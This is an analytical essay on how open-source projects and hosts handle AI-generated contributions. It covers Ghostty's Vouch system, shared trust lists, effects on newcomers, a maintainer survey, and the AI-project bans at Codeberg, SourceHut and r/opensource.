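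Flue, a toolkit for building AI agents, closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion, according to Latent Space. If the maintainers like the idea, their own agents write the code. They would keep the player's description of the freeze but not use her patch.

Some projects put their rules in instruction files for AI agents, such as AGENTS.md. One objection to Bitcoin Core's policy was that people who send slop don't read documents, but their agents may read these files. The instructions, like llama.cpp's notice to agents, are only a request, whereas a cap on GitHub works whether or not anyone reads it.

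### How vouching works at Ghostty

Ghostty combines prior approval with a list of people. Its maintainers welcome AI as a tool, and Hashimoto blames "highly unqualified people using AI" for the strict rules. Under an earlier version of its policy, outsiders could submit AI-generated code only for issues the maintainers had already accepted, and they risked an immediate ban for bad work. Under the later version, Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy*, outsiders must name the tool, describe how much it helped, and be able to explain the code without AI. Maintainers are exempt because they have already shown good judgement.

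SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that within weeks of Ghostty's disclosure rule taking effect, about half of the project's pull requests disclosed AI use. Only about 10% of the changes going into Linux 7.3 disclosed it. Ghostty's figure shows that many contributors will disclose AI use when a project asks, but the gap doesn't prove that Ghostty's rule was better, because the two projects attract different people.

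Honest disclosure didn't reduce the number of patches, however. In February 2026 Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that Willison (2026, *Vouch*) describes as a response to the "deluge of worthless AI-generated PRs". According to a copy of Ghostty's contribution guide, a newcomer opens a "Vouch Request" saying what she wants to change and why, which must be short and which she must write herself. If a maintainer approves, he replies "!vouch" and she can open pull requests. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people without a vouch, and even people who contributed before the system existed have to apply.

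Vouch stores its decisions in a plain text file. This invented example approves one person and denounces another:

```
github:ana-pereira
-github:patch-machine Sent untested fixes
```

When somebody opens a pull request, Vouch checks whether they are vouched for, denounced or unknown. A project can then close pull requests from everyone who isn't vouched for, as Ghostty does, or only from people it has denounced. Collaborators with write access don't need a vouch.

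*Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026; mitchellh is Hashimoto's username) by default requires collaborators to have at least GitHub's "triage" role to vouch for others. That role lets people sort issues without changing code. A later update lets projects keep a separate list of people who may vouch, so a project could ask experienced contributors to vouch for newcomers without giving them any other powers.

When Ghostty denounces someone, it adds their name to a public list, and bots close everything they later send to the project, including bug reports. The contribution guide reserves this for people who repeatedly break the rules or submit poor work. But the AI policy doesn't mention repetition, so someone could apparently be denounced for one bad AI-generated patch.

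How much time vouching saves depends on whether volunteers can tell anything about a patch from a short request. As an invented example, suppose forty people want to contribute in a week, ten of them with good patches, and the volunteers have ten hours. If each review takes an hour and they choose at random, they will find two or three good patches. Reading forty requests at three minutes each takes two hours and leaves time for eight reviews. If they approve eight of the ten good contributors and only six of the other thirty, they should find four or five good patches in those eight reviews. But if the other thirty have AI write convincing requests and 24 of them are approved, the volunteers will find only two good patches, slightly fewer than they would have found without vouching.

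### What happens when projects share lists?

Vouch can also read other projects' lists. If the emulator's maintainers trusted Ghostty's list, a person vouched for at Ghostty could send them a fix without applying again, but a person denounced there couldn't, even if the emulator's maintainers had never seen their work. Ghostty doesn't have to give a reason when it denounces someone, so the emulator's maintainers might not know what the person had done.

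*A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by an outside programmer, rosslazer, describes a program that searches GitHub for Vouch files and gives each person a score. A vouch from a project with many stars counts for more. rosslazer wanted projects to be able to use the scores to approve contributors automatically. But stars measure a project's popularity, not how carefully its maintainers choose people, and Ghostty's maintainers vouch for newcomers before seeing any of their code.

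Sharing lists also spreads mistakes. Suppose twenty projects accept one another's vouches, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular dishonest person. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them lets that person into all twenty. If the projects also share denouncements, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly denouncing a particular honest person, there is the same 64% chance that the person is denounced across all twenty. A project can reduce the risk by importing only a few lists, or by requiring vouches from two projects.

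### How newcomers become maintainers

Researchers often describe an open-source project as an onion. As Afroz and colleagues explain, people start in the outer layer as users, begin reporting problems or helping others, then send patches, and a few eventually become core developers. The first patch matters partly because its mistakes show a reviewer what the newcomer has misunderstood. One mentor had enjoyed reviewing flawed first attempts because they were a "genuine effort to learn", but now felt like unpaid help for robots. Another could no longer see where contributors were confused because an LLM had hidden the gaps in their understanding.

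Newcomers were already having a harder time before most of these closures, since the merge rate for one-time contributors fell in 2025. Reviewers have also become less patient. Hashimoto told SpecStory about a contributor who left Ghostty's community after harsh feedback on a poor pull request. Hashimoto felt bad about it and thought he would have been more patient ten years earlier.

Kling acknowledges what Ladybird is giving up, writing that many of its maintainers "came up through open source by sending patches". The loss may take years to show. Suppose a project has ten maintainers, loses one a year, and needs three years to train a replacement. If it stops accepting newcomers today, the people already learning can keep the team at ten for three years, but it then shrinks to five over the next five years.

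Some projects depend on this path more than others. tldraw, for example, is a company and can hire programmers. AI agents can also take over work that outsiders used to do. Vercel, a web software company, set up a team of agents for its AI SDK project. Four weeks later, according to a Vercel account quoted by Latent Space, the agents were writing 25 to 35% of the project's merged pull requests. But agents don't replace a maintainer who leaves. Fred Schott, who created Flue, asked what happens when a project keeps narrowing and its few maintainers "go on vacation".

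Joplin's maintainer would answer that committed newcomers usually make themselves known on the forum or in issues first. This other way of joining suits people who enjoy discussion, but it is much less useful to those who learn mainly by changing code and having it reviewed.

### What would maintainers rather do?

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how their projects were coping, and drew up a list of 11 strategies. They then asked people involved in open source how likely they were to adopt each one, and received 229 valid responses. Support was highest for measures that take little work:

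| Strategy | Effort | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests and checks | Low | 73% |
| Close pull requests with obvious warning signs unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Make contributors show that they understand their code | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
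| Flag risky submissions, for example by account age or size | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent and plan before the code | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or a trusted person's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

Vouching belongs in the second-to-last row, so most respondents did not favor it. They may have objected more to the work involved than to the principle, and Vouch automates some of that work. The least popular strategy, sharing the sorting among more people, is the only one that directly adds human help, but it requires spare volunteers.

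The survey measured what people expected to do, so it doesn't establish what works. Afroz and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and by emailing people at the 294 projects they had studied, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The list also omits closing a project to all outsiders, so the survey didn't measure support for tldraw's approach.

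Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which projects protect their reviewers by shutting out the people who would later replace them. They compare this to defending a website against an attack by unplugging the server. Their reasoning about the delay is convincing, but they didn't follow any closed projects to see whether maintainers ran out. They also treat the popularity of the first two strategies as a sign that projects are already heading for the trap. The most popular one, stricter testing, is weak evidence of this because it doesn't exclude anybody and may help newcomers find their own mistakes. Closing suspicious patches without review is more worrying, since a beginner's rough first attempt can look suspicious. The closures at Ladybird and Joplin are better evidence for the warning than the survey is.

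The researchers recommend instead asking contributors for small signs of engagement, such as an explanation of why a change is needed and which alternatives failed. Someone who had worked on the problem could answer quickly. The researchers accept that AI agents may also learn to answer such questions.

### Who needs AI to take part?

Some contributors use AI because they find writing in English hard. Robles and German say that AI can help people express their ideas and understand unfamiliar code. Yet several projects that allow AI code if contributors disclose it, including the Python libraries NumPy and SciPy and the media server Jellyfin, prohibit AI-written issue descriptions. Robles and German explain that tests can help separate good code from bad, but a report of an imaginary bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce it.

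That is a sensible reason to refuse reports an AI made up, but it doesn't apply to a translation of what a person saw. Godot allows machine translation of human writing, and Zig lets people post in their own language. At Ghostty, newcomers may use AI help in discussions if they review and edit the result, but they must write their vouch requests in their own voice. It is unclear from the guide whether they could write a request in Spanish and have a model translate it.

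Joplin's maintainer has little sympathy for contributors who use AI to reply to him and give their poor English as the reason. He says their English will never improve that way. He has presumably had many frustrating conversations with people who were just passing on a chatbot's replies. But contributors who understand the code and struggle only with English come under the same suspicion. Joplin still accepts translations of the program from newcomers. When a Persian speaker offered to complete the Persian translation by hand, the maintainer agreed because automatic checks can handle the file.

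Disabled contributors get less attention. None of the 11 strategies mentions them, and Robles and German's criteria for comparing policies don't include accessibility. Suppose a programmer's injured hands let her type for only ten minutes a day. She designs a fix, tells an agent exactly what to write and checks every line. She could meet RPCS3's requirement that she understand the code, and she could stay within a cap on pull requests. Zig's ban on LLM-written code would exclude her, even though she only needs help with typing. A project could make exceptions, but she might then have to tell strangers about her disability. A rule about understanding avoids that, because she can meet it the same way everyone else does.

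### Can projects rely on people they trust?

Lists of trusted people reduce the number of patches from strangers, but they don't make the remaining code safe. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) describes the attack on XZ, the compression software, as a years-long operation that seems to have involved manipulating the one unpaid engineer in charge. Nobody hijacked an account, though people often cite the attack as proof that trusted accounts can be compromised. The first known open-source change from an account called JiaT75, in 2021, had replaced a function in another project with a less secure one, and nobody noticed at the time.

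A patient attacker like that could probably get a vouch with just a plausible request, and a few good patches would make him look better than most newcomers. Vouch doesn't let him merge anything, so a reviewer could still catch him. The danger is that reviewers check trusted people's code less carefully. A hijacked account is a different risk, because its owner may have earned that trust honestly. Choinière's empty bypass list limits how many pull requests the hijacker can open, but a single malicious patch can do harm if somebody merges it.

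Giving more people the power to merge code is also risky. Jazzband, a group that shared the upkeep of Python projects, let every member change the code directly. In March, Jannis Leidel announced that it was closing because the flood of AI-generated spam had made this unsafe (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ladybird has instead left a small group to decide what enters the browser and answer for it. That leaves fewer accounts to hijack. But XZ had only one maintainer, and his isolation seems to have made him easier to manipulate. A project that keeps newcomers out for years could end up in the same position.

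## Can a hosting site or forum refuse AI-written projects?

A shared service, such as a hosting site or forum, can refuse an entire AI-written project, even if its maintainers like using AI, whereas a project that bans AI code turns away patches from other people. Flathub adopted such a rule for its application catalogue in May. Two code hosts, Codeberg and SourceHut, and Reddit's r/opensource forum have since adopted similar rules.

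Suppose the maintainers of the emulator that freezes are happy to merge AI-written fixes. Normally that decision is theirs, because they review the code and deal with the bugs. But if their host bans AI-written projects, they have to change how they work or move to another host. The code is easy to move, but years of bug reports, discussions and links from other sites are harder to transfer.

Some of the best arguments for a project's ban don't apply to a host. Codeberg doesn't review the code it stores, so its staff don't lose an evening to a bad patch. It also has no need to play contributor poker, but it does have to pay for disks and servers.

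### What Codeberg's members voted for

Codeberg, where Zig now keeps its code, belongs to a German non-profit association. The association's active members discuss proposals at an annual assembly and vote afterwards. People who only have an account on the site can't vote.

Codeberg's members accepted two proposals about AI in a two-week vote that ended on 22 July. One commits Codeberg never to train AI models on its users' code or data. AI companies can still train on the public code, since anyone can download it.

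The other proposal, the ban on AI-written projects, passed by 358 votes to 144 (71% in favor, excluding 14 abstentions). Turnout was around 50%, so a little over a third of all active members voted for it.

The new clause is point 2.7 of Codeberg's terms of use, according to It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*. Users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, such as Claude and OpenAI Codex. The stated reasons are the unclear copyright status of such projects and the lack of safeguards against harmful code. Borisov quotes the clause in full in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*.

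Borisov points out that the clause makes no exception for code a human has reviewed. The worry about harmful code makes this hard to explain, because a careful review would often catch such code. The copyright worry explains it better, because reviewing AI-written code doesn't change who owns it.

### Why they wanted a ban

In their post for Codeberg, Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues' main practical complaint is that one person with an LLM can use as much storage and testing time as a large team. They hardly mention harmful code. They see projects with a single developer and virtually no users that consume as much as some of Codeberg's largest community projects, or more. Codeberg pays for this with donations, and a type of drive that cost €700 some years ago now costs €3,700.

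Codeberg's post doesn't give the share of its resources that AI-written projects use. As an invented example, suppose Codeberg needs ten of those drives and AI-written projects fill two of them. Ten drives used to cost €7,000 and now cost €37,000. Removing the AI-written projects would save €7,400, about a quarter of the €30,000 increase.

The ban would do even less about web crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect training data. These crawlers overload Codeberg's databases by requesting every page, including old versions of files that haven't changed. They would presumably keep doing this even if all the code on Codeberg were written by hand.

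In *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*, Sneddon (2026) contrasts Codeberg's ban with Flathub's, which was mostly about the burden on volunteer reviewers. It's FOSS supported Codeberg's decision, arguing that a growing non-profit can't risk cost overruns.

In Codeberg's post, Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues also argue that LLMs weaken collaboration by encouraging people to generate single-use programs, which nobody then maintains, when they might have improved shared ones. Meanwhile, maintainers of shared programs have to review more low-effort patches, and careful contributors face false accusations of using AI. The post describes a "vicious cycle" in which working together becomes less rewarding, so more people generate their own programs.

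The hundreds of forks of PlayStation 5 emulators suggest that something like this does happen. But a host's ban can't stop people from generating single-use programs, which they can put on GitHub or keep on their own computers.

The ban could also worsen the mistrust. Trailers such as "Assisted-by" would show Codeberg's moderators how much a project relies on AI, so a maintainer who wants to stay on the site has a reason to stop adding them.

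### What counts as "mostly" AI-written?

Codeberg hasn't set a percentage, and its moderators don't plan to spend much time scanning for AI code. They also won't delete projects en masse or draw up a list of repositories to remove. They intend to work out the rule case by case, starting from some informal guidelines:

- **Unlikely to be affected:** projects with an active community that maintains the software, projects with a significant history from before LLMs, and projects that accept some LLM-written contributions but don't otherwise use LLMs heavily.
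- **Discouraged but probably tolerated:** experiments and side projects that use few resources, and custom scripts that would never have attracted a community anyway.
- **Possibly no longer welcome:** projects that autonomous agents create, projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs, projects that use far more resources than their developers could have needed for hand-written work, and projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools for using LLMs.

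Even the owners of projects in the last group don't have to move right away.

These guidelines are only partly about who wrote the code. A small script written entirely by Claude breaks the clause, but moderators will probably leave it alone. Bun would be a harder case if it were on Codeberg. Most of its code is now Claude's translation, and its developers use LLMs heavily. But it also has an active community, which puts it in both the first group and the last, so moderators would have to decide whether its community or its AI use mattered more.

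Under one guideline, Codeberg may no longer welcome users who break a project's own policy by sending LLM contributions. Somebody who keeps sending AI-written patches to Zig could therefore get into trouble with Codeberg as well as with Zig's maintainers.

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, calls the rule vague in *Codeberg Divides* (2026) and expects it to be hard to enforce. He says he couldn't work out what percentage of his own recent projects a model wrote. He thinks Codeberg should either ban LLMs outright or, if its real objection is to spam and excessive use of resources, write rules against those.

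Resource limits would address the complaint about cost better than the ban does, because a hand-written project that runs enormous tests every hour costs Codeberg as much as an AI-written project that does the same. But limits wouldn't satisfy members who object to AI-written software itself, as many of the 358 presumably do.

Ronacher also predicts that "the center will leave", apparently meaning people who use AI in moderation. So far there is little public evidence that people have left or that Codeberg has removed projects, which isn't surprising because Codeberg plans to enforce the clause gently.

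### SourceHut's stricter rule

SourceHut (2026), a smaller code host, announced a policy close to the outright ban Ronacher had in mind. For new projects from 10 September, its terms prohibit original content "written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs or other generative AI. The rule covers code, bug reports and emails, as well as hand-written software with generative AI features. SourceHut's staff made the decision after discussing it with users, who they say broadly supported restrictions.

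The staff also complain about wasted resources, but they write that their reasons are more about "politics and ethics than anything else". They object to AI's energy use, its effects on workers, and companies' use of open-source code without regard for its licences. They accept that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results with them. The ban won't directly save much energy, because a developer who leaves for GitHub can keep using Claude. It mainly lets the staff state their position and gives people who share it somewhere to work.

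SourceHut's rule bans any AI-written original content, so nobody has to measure "mostly". A developer may still ask an LLM questions, have it review her work or use it to look for security holes, as long as she herself writes what she publishes. This allows private bug-hunting with an LLM, which Zig forbids.

The word "original" lets people keep copies of outside projects that accept AI code. A Linux developer can store her own copy of the kernel on SourceHut and prepare patches there, but the Linux project couldn't use SourceHut as its main host.

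SourceHut trusts users to be honest about AI use, as it does when they say they can't afford its fees. It won't use detection software, but it will suspend the account of anyone it discovers lying about AI use. Existing projects that used AI can stay if they stop using it, and SourceHut promises to act against users who shame or harass those projects' developers. Projects that want to continue using AI must plan to move elsewhere, with no fixed deadline, and the staff offer to help. These projects can also run SourceHut's open-source software on their own server.

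### What r/opensource announced

On 24 October, Wolvereness, a moderator of r/opensource, announced much broader rules. The forum would reject any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI" (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*).

Under the new rules, projects without AI also had to be at least a year old, be actively maintained, and have an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The person posting needed a Reddit account at least a year old with significant activity. Registered non-profits could get approval in advance to skip these minimums. Anybody else who tried to post and then asked for an exception would get a permanent ban.

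Wolvereness estimated that moderators received 20 such messages a day, which makes the last rule less vindictive than it sounds. If each message took three minutes to answer (an invented figure), moderators would together do an hour of unpaid work every day.

More than a dozen commenters asked whether the forum had just banned Linux, whose developers accept AI-assisted code. The wording that Zorz quotes did ban it. The new rules also excluded a program that a user called bikes-n-math had maintained for nine years without any AI. It had more than 300 stars on GitHub, but nobody else had contributed to it, as the rules required.

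*Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the forum stopped accepting posts that ask for maintainers or contributors. A solo developer therefore had to find collaborators elsewhere before she could announce her project on the forum.

The r/opensource moderators told people who don't speak English to "find a different community", because they couldn't tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. This led to accusations of xenophobia, according to the French article *Le subreddit r/opensource consacré aux projets open source bannit l'IA*. Popular AI suggests that moderators could ask for the original text. Someone who reads the language could then compare the two versions, though a model could have written the original too.

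Dan Brown, another moderator, publicly disagreed with the language rule. He had learned of the changes from automatic notifications and found no sign that the moderators had discussed them beforehand. He still credited Wolvereness with doing most of the difficult moderation work. On 26 October he announced he was leaving the team because of the stress and the escalating dispute.

The same day, a follow-up post promised adjustments. Wolvereness said Linux would remain welcome, and had suggested that incidental uses of AI, such as automatic captions, might be acceptable. Popular AI reports that the announced rules still conflicted with these exceptions on 27 October.

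### The same software under three sets of rules

The three services would treat the same program quite differently. This table applies their published rules to four examples, using r/opensource's rules as first announced:

| Project | Codeberg | SourceHut | r/opensource |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Linux kernel | Yes | Copies only | No, but the moderator later said yes |
| A nine-year-old hand-written program with one developer | Yes | Yes | No |
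| A small script that a model wrote | Against the terms, but probably tolerated | No | No |
| A hand-written program for running LLMs | Probably, though it may be unwelcome | No | No |

The clearest mistake is refusing the hand-written program with one developer. This doesn't keep any AI code out of r/opensource, and the program's nine years of maintenance are better evidence of commitment than two extra contributors would be. The moderators probably wanted a quick way to exclude weekend projects, but requiring projects to be a year old would already exclude most of those.

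### Who should decide?

Few people dispute that a service may choose what it hosts. Ronacher accepts that Codeberg is entirely within its rights. Codeberg has never tried to host everything, and Posch (2026) reported in *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* that it barred cryptocurrency projects as well. Its members support the service and have to fund its disks, so they have a strong claim to decide what it hosts.

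Ronacher's better point is that a vote doesn't make a service predictable. He wants a host to be reasonably neutral towards open-source software, and he argues that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be less neutral than a company. The people with the most to lose may also have no vote. For example, a developer who has kept a project on Codeberg for five years without joining the association had no say in the new terms.

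Vague terms also do more harm in a host's rules than in a project's rules for contributors. Godot's reviewers might wrongly decide that 20 lines are "substantial" and reject a patch, but the contributor can still keep it in her own fork. A project that Codeberg's moderators wrongly judge to be "mostly" AI-written may have to move to another host.

Suppose one developer used Claude to write most of a program that helps blind people read scanned letters, and 200 people depend on it. They don't care who wrote the code, and the program costs little to store. Under Codeberg's guidelines, the developer could reasonably hope that her users count as a community or that the moderators will tolerate a small side project. But she can't be sure, and if she moved the program, she would have to tell 200 people where to find updates.

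For now she can host her program elsewhere, including on GitHub or her own server, so one host's ban doesn't make it unavailable. But the ban does give GitHub another project, which Ronacher regrets because he wants GitHub to have real competition.

Developers can replace a hosting site's storage more easily than a forum's readers. Critics of r/opensource soon set up r/TrueOpenSource and r/OpenSourceAIAllowed, but a developer who posts there reaches only the people who have joined those forums.
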